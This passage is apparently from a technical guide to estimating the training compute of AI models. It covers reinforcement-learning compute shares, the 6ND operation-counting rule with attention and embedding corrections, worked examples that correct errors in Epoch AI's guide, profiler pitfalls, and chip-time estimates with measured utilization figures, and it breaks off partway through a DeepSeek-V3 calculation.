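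These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending. Even so, training compute is a poor measure of the cost of developing a model from scratch. The research budget is a better starting point for a company estimating how much computing it needs to catch up with a competitor.

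### How large reinforcement learning has become

According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later training. That month, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and developers began to expand reinforcement learning quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier, but Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage.

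The few early models with enough public detail varied enormously:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% |

The figures in the table are low partly because they exclude the reinforcement learning compute that other companies had already used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. NVIDIA and Microsoft first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples, many of which came from those two models, so their models benefited from that earlier training.

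By 2026, at least some models had used more compute after their base model's pretraining than during it. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model from Cursor, a maker of programming software. Cursor built it by scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model, and post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and used 85% of the total compute for additional training, which included both continued pretraining on code and reinforcement learning.

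Cursor's models specialise in programming, where software can check many answers automatically, and another company paid for the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, so developers of general models may divide their compute differently. But an experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the most efficient share rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. The model was tiny, and the result concerns success on the first attempt. For the larger models in the study, more reinforcement learning barely improved the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and sometimes reduced it.

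Operation counts also understate how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for it than for pretraining because generating text uses chips less efficiently, so the same number of FLOP takes more chip-hours.

### Why a pretraining series can flatten

A developer that keeps the same base model and expands reinforcement learning will show no growth at all in a series that records only pretraining. Suppose it releases four versions and uses ten times as much reinforcement learning for each new one:

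| Version | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Leaving out reinforcement learning causes an error of 1% in the estimate for the first version and a factor of 11 for the fourth. The total barely changes at first, so an analyst who checked only the early versions could reasonably conclude that the omission was harmless.

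OpenAI may have done something similar. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the company used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series while it scaled up reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for any of these stages. The evidence is clearer for Composer 1 and 1.5, because Cursor confirms that they share a base model. For Composer 2.5, counting only the base model's compute would miss 85% of the total.

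A plateau in training compute can also be real. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 even with every training stage included, so counting reinforcement learning would narrow the gap between them but not close it. It estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, and that OpenAI lacked the time and data to expand post-training enough to make up the difference.

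Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing much faster than total training compute for long once it makes up most of that total. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that tenfold increases every few months would bring it to the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about 4× a year. Extrapolating from the last step in the table above, a 5.5-fold rise between two versions, would be the same mistake as extrapolating from the jump that came with the first tensor cores.

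Changing what counts as training compute partway through a series creates a false jump. A safer method is to record the compute for pretraining, the reused base model, later training and generation in separate fields, then add up the same fields for every model. If a developer hasn't disclosed the split, a rough total with a wide range is more useful for a trend than an exact figure for pretraining alone.

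## Estimating training compute by counting operations

Epoch AI prefers operation counting to the chip-time method whenever a developer has disclosed enough to use it, because the count doesn't depend on a guess about utilization. For a language model, the whole estimate often fits on one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rule its usual form, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The rule is normally accurate to within about 10% for large language models trained on short contexts. For other networks it can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the layer-by-layer count used instead is easy to get wrong. Both worked examples in Epoch AI's guide to the method contain mistakes, one of 28% and the other of a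 factor of 700.

### Where the six comes from

Most layers of a neural network multiply a list of input values by a grid of parameters. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass requires 2 FLOP per parameter.

At each layer, the backward pass calculates how a change in each parameter would affect the error, which training uses to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how a change in each of the layer's inputs would affect the error. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so the backward pass uses this result to do the same calculations there. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass.

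| Step | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 |
| Backward pass, effect of each parameter | 2 |
| Backward pass, effect of each input | 2 |
| Total | 6 |

Generating text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, instead of the 6 for training, because it needs only the forward pass. Adjusting the parameters takes a few more operations per parameter, but training software does this only once per batch, and a batch usually contains thousands or millions of tokens.

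The two-to-one ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute has exceptions. The first layer has no layer below it, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass. With very small batches, the compute for adjusting the weights is no longer negligible, and the ratio can approach three to one. Neither exception matters much for a large model. Epoch AI's guide isn't fully consistent about the ratio. Its main formula multiplies the forward pass by 3, but its appendix on recurrent networks uses 3.5, which would raise an estimate by 17%.

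### Choosing D and N

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique. The model processed its code data 2.3 times on average, but less than three-quarters of its multilingual web data. D is therefore 23.8 trillion. Using the unique-token count would make the compute estimate 42% too low, and multiplying 23.8 trillion by the average number of epochs would count the repeats twice.

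The D in 6ND is the number of tokens processed in training, but it is easy to mistake for the size of the dataset because Kaplan and colleagues use D for that. They write the compute rule as 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of training steps. Most of their runs took 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Their dataset had 2.3 × 10¹⁰ tokens, so using its size as D in 6ND would give an answer 5.7 times too low.

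N needs even more care. Beam is a mixture of experts: most of its layers contain 256 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks 8 of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic on that token. N should therefore be the active parameters, which number 23.4 billion out of 501.3 billion:

6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 21 times too high. It would also put Beam's pretraining well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when it used about a third of the threshold amount.

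Embeddings are a smaller complication. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The table can hold hundreds of millions of parameters, but looking up a row takes no multiplication. The output layer is the same size and does take 2 FLOP per parameter, because the model has to score every token in the vocabulary. N should therefore include the output layer but not a separate embedding table. If a model uses the same parameters for both, N should include them once.

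Published parameter counts don't always distinguish between the input and output tables. Adding up Beam's layers from their dimensions gives 23.4 billion active parameters only if both tables are included, at 0.78 billion each. Without the input table, N is 22.7 billion and the compute estimate falls by 3%.

Kaplan and colleagues left both grids out of N and the output layer out of their compute figures. These omissions hardly matter for a large model but cause serious errors for a small one. In exact counts from *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by an AI agent, the output layer accounts for 14.1% of the operations in a model with about 0.5 billion parameters and 3.6% in one with 8 billion. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), leaving out the output layer makes compute figures for small models systematically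 too low. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies the treatment of embeddings as a main reason later researchers got different results from Kaplan and colleagues on how model size should grow with compute.

### Counting connections instead of parameters

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. Epoch AI's general formula drops that assumption:

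Training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

A connection is one multiplication of an input value by a parameter. The factor of 3 accounts for the forward and backward passes. Apart from attention, a transformer has one connection per parameter per token, so the formula reduces to 6ND for N parameters and D training tokens.

Convolutional networks, which process images, have far more connections than parameters because they slide a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the image and reuse it at every position. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters but needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds for each image, or about 12 per parameter. If each image counts as one example, 6ND would understate AlexNet's training compute by a factor of about 12.

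This table gives the main layer types. Biases and activation functions, which add very little, are left out.

| Layer | Parameters | FLOP in a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, n inputs to m outputs | n × m | 2 × n × m |
| Convolution, F filters of K × K pixels and C channels, output of H′ × W′ positions | K² × C × F | 2 × K² × C × F × H′ × W′ |
| LSTM, n inputs to m outputs, for each step | 4 × (n + m) × m | 8 × (n + m) × m |
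| Embedding table, V tokens of width d | V × d | 0 |
| Attention, width d and context T, for each token | 4 × d² | 8 × d² + 4 × T × d |

(An LSTM is a layer that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward.)

Epoch AI's current documentation has the wrong formula for convolutions. It gives 2 × H² × W² × C × F ÷ S², where H and W are the height and width of the input and S is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. This formula omits the filter's size, although a larger filter requires more operations. The table in Epoch AI's older guide has the correct formula. Both documents also include one factor of C too many for transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image instead of shrinking it.

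### The attention correction

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens. Much of its computation is multiplication by parameters, which 6ND includes. But attention also multiplies token vectors by each other, and 6ND omits these operations because they involve no parameters.

A model of width d represents each token as d numbers. With a context of T tokens, each layer compares the current token with all T tokens, which takes T × d multiply-adds. It then computes a weighted sum over the same tokens, which takes another T × d. At two FLOP per multiply-add, the forward pass takes 4Td FLOP per token in each layer, and the forward and backward passes together take 12Td.

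A layer of a standard transformer has 12d² parameters: 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. At 6 FLOP each, they cost 72d² per token. Attention between tokens therefore adds this fraction to the 6ND estimate:

12Td ÷ 72d² = T ÷ (6d)

In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. This makes about half of the comparisons unnecessary, and software that skips them halves the correction to T ÷ (12d).

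| Width d | Context T | Added by attention | Added with causal masking exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8% | 4% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 133% | 67% |
| 16,384 | 1,000,000 | 1,017% | 509% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 17% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 67% | 33% |

Published formulas differ by a factor of two on the attention term. Kaplan and colleagues use the smaller figure, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* cites two later papers that use the larger one. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives 12Td per layer and then halves it for the mask. The halved term is the better estimate of the operations performed, since modern attention software skips most of the masked comparisons. Comparisons between models require the same convention for all of them.

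*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a width of 16,384, 126 layers and a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The rule gives the same compute for the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used, so the budget probably leaves out attention.

Meta trained the model mostly with a context of 8,192 tokens, at which attention adds 4% to the compute estimate. It then lengthened the context to 128K in six stages over about 800 billion tokens, according to *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024). Even if all 800 billion had used the longest context, attention would have added only 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those stages. The total correction for attention is less than 8%, because the long-context stages covered only a twentieth of the tokens.

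6ND would underestimate the compute for a run that used long contexts throughout, because it leaves out attention. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that a forward pass of Llama 3 405B over a million-token prompt takes 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for attention and 8.1 × 10¹⁷ for the parameters. Training triples both terms, so 6ND would miss five-sixths of the compute at that context length.

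The shortcut T ÷ (6d) applies only to models with the standard shape. A more general formula is 2 × L × T × a ÷ N, where L is the number of layers and a is the combined width of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. For the smaller model in *ForgeTrain*, the shortcut with masking gives an addition of 33%, while the exact count gives 23%. The shortcut is too high because the model has a wider feed-forward block than the standard design and its output layer adds parameters.

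Many recent models also restrict attention to reduce computation. In five out of every six of Beam's layers, each token attends to only the nearest 512 tokens. With training sequences of 16,384 tokens, attention adds about 5% to the estimate, compared with 23% if every layer had covered the whole sequence. That 5% is roughly offset by the 3% subtracted for the input embeddings. The full count is about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 2% of 6 × 23.4 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens.

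### The 2017 Transformer

Epoch AI illustrates a layer-by-layer count with the large version of the original transformer, a translation model that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained at Google and described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation, and each has six layers. Each encoder layer has one attention block and each decoder layer has two, because the decoder also attends to the encoder's output. Every layer also has one feed-forward block, so the model has 18 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks.

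The model's width is 1,024, and each attention block has 16 heads. Each head reduces the 1,024 numbers representing a token to 64. In its example, Epoch AI gives each head an input of 64 numbers instead of 1,024, which puts an attention block at 2.6 × 10⁶ FLOP per token when the correct figure is 8.5 × 10⁶.

The example also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000, while the English–German model used about 37,000. This table shows the effect of correcting both figures:

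| Part of the model | FLOP per token, Epoch AI | FLOP per token, corrected | Parameters, Epoch AI | Parameters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 22 million | 75 million |
| Feed-forward blocks | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 101 million | 101 million |
| Embeddings and output layer | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁷ | 92 million | 38 million |
| Total | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 215 million | 214 million |

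The FLOP figures are for a forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens per batch, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens:

4.3 × 10⁸ × 3 × 7.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 6.97 × 10¹⁸, which is 28% lower. The 6ND rule, with the 213 million parameters that Vaswani and colleagues report, supports the corrected count:

6 × 2.13 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's parameter total matched the published one, but only because two errors offset each other. Epoch's example undercounts the attention blocks by 53 million parameters. It also overcounts by 54 million because it treats two embedding tables and an output layer as separate, although Vaswani and colleagues used a single matrix for all three. Only the first error affects the compute estimate much, since embedding tables need no arithmetic.

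The token count is another possible source of error. Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Source tokens pass only through the encoder and target tokens only through the decoder, so each token uses about half of the model on average. When using the full parameter count, D should therefore be about 25,000 token pairs per batch, not 50,000 tokens.

Vaswani and colleagues published their own figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than twice the corrected count. They used the chip-time method:

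8 chips × 3.5 days × 86,400 s/day × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

"Attention Is All You Need" gives 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s as the sustained speed of NVIDIA's P100, but that is close to the chip's peak in FP32. The paper's published training compute is therefore what the chips could have done at full speed. Dividing the corrected count by that figure gives a utilization of about 42%, which is plausible for the time. The result is similar for the smaller version of the model, which has 65 million parameters and was trained for 100,000 steps. Its count is 9.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 30% of the published 3.3 × 10¹⁸.

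Doubling the token count by mistake would have given 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, much closer to the published figure. An analyst who trusted the published figure could easily have treated the agreement as confirmation.

### An image-sequence network

The other example in Epoch AI's guide is an invented network that classifies sequences of images. Each sequence has 20 images of 400 × 400 pixels with five channels. A convolution with 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels processes each image, moving two pixels at a time, and produces a 200 × 200 grid with 16 values at each position. An LSTM with 256 outputs processes these 640,000 values for each image in turn. A small final layer then selects one of ten classes. Training runs for 10 epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences per batch.

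For the convolution, Epoch AI uses the formula without the filter size and gets 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP per image. The correct formula gives:

2 × 5² × 5 × 16 × 200 × 200 = 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP

The printed figure is 6,400 times too high. It is the operation count for a fully connected layer, in which each of the 640,000 output values depends on all 800,000 input values. In a convolution with these filters, each output value depends on only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 inputs.

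The error also changes which part of the network matters. Epoch AI correctly puts the LSTM at about 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOP per image but then ignores it because the convolution seems to be hundreds of times more expensive. In fact the LSTM does about 89% of the work:

| Part | FLOP per image, Epoch AI | FLOP per image, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1.024 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| LSTM | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
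| Final layer | 5,120 per sequence | 5,120 per sequence |

The network processes 10 × 100 × 128 × 20 = 2.56 million images during training, so the corrected total is:

(1.6 × 10⁸ + 1.31 × 10⁹) × 3 × 2.56 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's total is 7.9 × 10¹⁸, about 700 times as much. The convolution is the first layer, so its backward pass takes less compute than the factor of 3 implies, but accounting for this would lower the corrected total by only 4%.

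Epoch AI's current documentation gives this formula, so it could lead to false entries in the database. A user who applied it to a real convolutional network would overestimate each layer's compute by a factor of H × W ÷ K², which is largest for big images and small filters. The example itself doesn't create a false entry, because nobody trained the network it describes.

### Checks that catch these errors

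Comparing the result with 6ND takes a minute and reveals both mistakes. In the Transformer example, Epoch AI's count gives 1.5 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass, but a model that shares its embeddings should need at least 2. In the image-sequence example, nearly all of the 656 million parameters are in the LSTM, and 6ND gives 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, far below the count of 7.9 × 10¹⁸. 6ND works there only because the LSTM uses each parameter once per image. For a mostly convolutional network, the layer count should be well above 6ND, so the comparison is much less useful.

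One can check a single layer by counting the inputs that feed each output. The count should equal the input width for a fully connected layer or an attention head, and K² × C for a convolution. Epoch AI's attention heads fail this check, with 64 inputs per output instead of 1,024, as does its convolution, with 800,000 instead of 125.

Parameter totals are a weaker check, as the Transformer shows. It helps to compare the parts as well as the total, and to find out whether the model shares its embeddings before counting them.

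Epoch AI recommends also making a chip-time estimate and comparing the two. If the network in the image-sequence example had been real, the comparison would have exposed an error that large. The error in the Transformer example would have gone unnoticed, because 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP implies a utilization of 30%, which is as believable as 42%.

If the implied speed is above the chip's peak, something must be wrong. *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on faster attention for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, gives an example. Another project's benchmark counts the comparisons that causal masking makes unnecessary, which doubles the operation count. By that convention, FLAMIA's software would appear to reach up to 4,885 × 10¹² FLOP/s, more than the chip can do. The error was visible only because the software was already running at over half of the peak speed. In a whole training run with 25% utilization, the same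 error would give a plausible 50%.

### Why profilers don't settle the question

A profiler counts operations automatically, but it needs the model's code, which outsiders often lack. Profiler counts are also subject to the same kinds of errors as counts done by hand, and the output shows less of how the number was calculated.

Hobbhahn tested several operation-counting tools on 13 image-classification networks for Epoch AI. The tools agreed closely on the forward pass after he adjusted for some counting a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Most couldn't measure the backward pass. The one that could, which used NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. Its count per image also changed with the batch size, which should make no difference. After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, the backward pass took about twice as many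 operations as the forward pass for most networks. That supports the usual factor of 3 for the two passes combined, although he suspected that the tool still miscounted two of the networks.

Those tests predate most of today's language models, but newer tools also miscount operations, particularly in attention. Some profilers count the operations in layers that have parameters but miss the multiplication of tokens by each other. *Attention-Driven Training-Free Efficiency Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports this fault in THOP, a popular counting tool. THOP's count grew in proportion to the number of image tokens, but the number of operations in attention should grow with the square of that number. A quick way to find this error is to double the number of tokens and check whether the count more than doubles.

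Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, found a similar omission in another tool, calflops. They were training small transformers that attend across both the rows and columns of data tables. Multiplying parameters by tokens would not have worked for such a model. They replaced the tool's figures with a formula for their own architecture and recalculated the compute of every affected run. Table sizes varied during training, so they applied the formula to each group of tables and added up the results.

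Two profilers can also give different operation counts for the same network. *RF-DETR* (2025), a study of object-detection models, compares CalFLOPs with a counter built into PyTorch. For one model, LW-DETR, CalFLOPs' count was 38% above the published figure and PyTorch's was 92% above it. LW-DETR's developers had probably reported multiply-adds as FLOP, which would explain a factor of about two. For the other two models, PyTorch's counts were within about 1% of the published figures, while CalFLOPs matched one figure exactly and was 11% too high for the other.

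Operation counts for large training runs usually come from a formula built into the training software, which can be out of date for a new architecture. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes two such cases in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models. In one, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The software assumed the experts worked on all 2,048 and overstated the operations about threefold. In the other, the software treated every layer of a mixed architecture as ordinary attention followed by a dense feed-forward block. It reported a utilization of 24.5%, while a separate measurement gave 15.6%.

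Developers' compute and utilization figures can contain the same errors, because they often come from these built-in formulas. Repeating the count by hand is therefore worthwhile when the architecture is public, even if the developer has published a total. A profiler is most useful for the forward pass of an unusual network whose code is available. The analyst can test it on a single fully connected layer to see how it counts a multiply-add, add any missing attention operations, and multiply the result by three.

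## Estimating training compute from chips and running time

The chip-time method multiplies four quantities:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The first three factors give the maximum computation the chips could have done. Most of the difficulty is in estimating utilization, the share of that maximum that the run achieved. Developers who measured it in 2025 and 2026 found values from 8% to 51%. One 2026 report uses 85% for a stage where the model's size and token count imply about 7%.

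### Finding each input

Some papers give the number of chips and the duration, while others give only the product. Epoch AI accepts either, so 128 TPU v3 chips running for two days count as 256 chip-days. It is harder to tell which hours a developer counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 H200-hours for one language model, excluding tests, retries and discarded runs. But its 4,977 hours for a long-context stage cover all the time the developers held the cluster, including startup and recovery. A utilization figure measured during active training would be too high for that stage.

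The peak speed depends on the chip and the number format. When a paper doesn't name the chip and the institution gives no clue, an analyst can use a typical speed for that year. Epoch AI's older guide has a table of average speeds by year, based on 35 publications, but some of the averages are too high. Its FP16 average for 2019 is 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a third above the peak of the A100, which came out a year later. Google quoted the same speed for a board with four TPU v3 chips, so the table probably counts a board as one chip. For a run that used V100s, the average would make the compute estimate more than three times too high.

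If the format is missing too, Epoch AI assumes FP32 for most models trained before 2019. For later models it assumes a 16-bit format if they come from large companies, whose engineers work to make training cheaper. Academic projects are less predictable. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, and most hadn't tried to optimise their training runs, so it suggests looking up the default settings of the software the project used. PyTorch has a feature that chooses a format for each operation, but the programmer has to turn it on, so FP32 remains a reasonable guess for a small project after 2020. Epoch AI's older guide is mistaken in stating that PyTorch has used FP16 automatically since mid-2020.

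Epoch AI now uses a language model to sort the training runs in its database by number format. The error rate was 4% on a validation set of 192 models, though the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. This is good enough for studying which formats developers use, but one wrong label can greatly change a single compute estimate. Even a correct "FP16" label doesn't show whether the run used tensor cores. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format or whether they used tensor cores. Epoch AI thinks these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

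### ImageGPT

OpenAI's ImageGPT, from 2020, generates pictures one pixel at a time. OpenAI wrote that its large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, but Epoch AI found no mention of the number format. It assumed FP16 on tensor cores, because a large company had trained the model in 2020, and a utilization of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The estimate falls sharply if the run used slower arithmetic:

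| Assumed arithmetic | V100 peak | Estimate at 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, tensor cores | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 3.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Counting operations suggests that one of the lower figures is closer. According to OpenAI's paper on ImageGPT, the large model has 1.36 billion parameters and was trained for a million steps of 128 images each. An image has 1,024 or 2,304 tokens, depending on the resolution, so 6ND gives between 1.1 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 4% to 9% of the tensor-core peak, or 32% to 71% of the FP32 peak. OpenAI may have trained the model in FP32, or it may have used the tensor cores inefficiently. In either case, Epoch AI's worked example is probably at least three times too high.

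### What utilization measures

The usual measure is model FLOP utilization, often shortened to MFU. It divides the operations that the model's design requires by the number the chips could have performed in the same time. Developers usually calculate it from training speed:

Utilization = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

No large run comes near 100% utilization. The arithmetic units often wait for data from memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Chips in a cluster also wait for results from each other, and some steps can't begin until others finish. Matrices with awkward dimensions leave parts of a tensor core idle. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% utilization for image networks on single GPUs, where no time goes to communication between chips, and considers anything above 75% very unlikely.

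Some of the work that chips do doesn't count as useful. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore discard activations and calculate them again when they need them. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

Model operations: 6ND

All hardware operations: 6ND + 2ND = 8ND

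A run with a model utilization of 30% then has a hardware utilization of 40%. An analyst who puts the 40% into the chip-time formula overestimates training compute by a third, because the 40% includes recomputation, which adds nothing to what the model learns. The European Commission leaves recomputation out of training compute, and Reflection AI leaves it out of the utilization it reports for Beam.

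Older sources often don't distinguish between hardware and model utilization. For example, Epoch AI's guide cites a 2021 study by researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft as evidence that large language models could achieve 43% to 52% utilization. The study's operation count included full recomputation, so model utilization was only about 32% to 39%.

NVIDIA's monitoring software reports a third number with almost the same name, "GPU utilization", which is more misleading. It measures the share of time in which the chip is running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can still show 100%. This number is useful for finding idle machines, but it doesn't belong in the formula.

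### From 30–40% to measured values

OpenAI assumed 33% utilization in 2018. In 2022, Epoch AI suggested 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The evidence at the time already varied widely, from about 25% for GPT-3 to 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. One forecaster had assumed 10% for teams that didn't try hard to optimise and 25% for large projects that did. Epoch AI's current documentation gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models.

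More developers, including small teams, now publish measurements. Examples include reports on a family of Romanian language models (*Neurograf v1*, 2026), models for Turkish law (*Mecellem Models*, 2026) and a European language model (*EngGPT2*, 2026). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed speed figures for the system that trained DeepSeek-V3.

| Training run | Chips | Utilization | What the figure covers |
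|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 39% | Training steps, against the BF16 peak |
| Beam | GB300 | 21% | Steady pretraining |
| Beam | GB300 | 18% | All executed pretraining steps |
| Neurograf, 160 million parameters | H100 | 12% | Representative speed |
| Neurograf, 1.5 and 3.2 billion | H100 | About 51% | Representative speed |
| Neurograf, 6 billion | H100 | 42% | Representative speed |
| Mecellem, 1.7 billion | H100 | 20–21% | Median, without checkpoints and validation |
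| Mecellem, 4 billion | H100 | 19% | Median |
| EngGPT2, pretraining | A100 | 21% | Whole stage |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | A100 | 8% | Whole stage |

Several of these are below 30%, so Epoch AI's typical range seems too high for many recent runs. It may still fit the largest developers, who have the most to gain from optimisation and publish the least. That isn't a safe assumption, though, because Beam reached only 21% on 6,144 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs. Beam is also a mixture of experts, a design that usually has to send tokens between chips to reach the right experts.

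Model size doesn't have a simple effect on utilization. Epoch AI expected smaller models to have higher utilization because they move less data between chips, which fits the fall from 51% to 42% between the larger Neurograf models. But the smallest model had by far the lowest utilization, even though it processed the most tokens per second, about 664,000. Its matrices were probably too small to use an H100 fully.

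Utilization also depends on the period over which developers measure it. Beam's 18% is an average over executed steps, including the slow warm-up after each restart. Reflection AI used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, which would allow 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU. Beam's pretraining needed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12% of that. If all the chips were reserved throughout, the difference between 18% and 12% is probably time when no steps were running. Anyone multiplying chips by calendar days therefore needs a lower utilization than the developer reports. Applying the steady 21% to Beam would give an estimate 70% too high.

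Later training stages tend to have lower utilization than pretraining. In *EngGPT2*, utilization falls from 21% in pretraining to 14% in long-context training and below 10% in post-training. A single utilization figure for a whole project works only if pretraining took most of the chip-hours, as it did in *EngGPT2* (about 235,000 of 250,000).

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

When a developer publishes the parameters, tokens and chip-hours, an analyst can use both methods and solve for utilization:

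Implied utilization = 6ND ÷ (chip-seconds × peak FLOP/s)

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours. The chips could have performed:

30.84 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The operation count is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the implied utilization is 35%. Erben and colleagues made a more detailed count that allows for the long texts near the end of training. They got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the implied utilization to 37%. Meta measured 38% to 43% during training. Hardware failures explain little of the remaining difference. They occurred about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they lowered utilization by only 1%. Other pauses and the hours Meta spent on later training stages could account for some of the difference.

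DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

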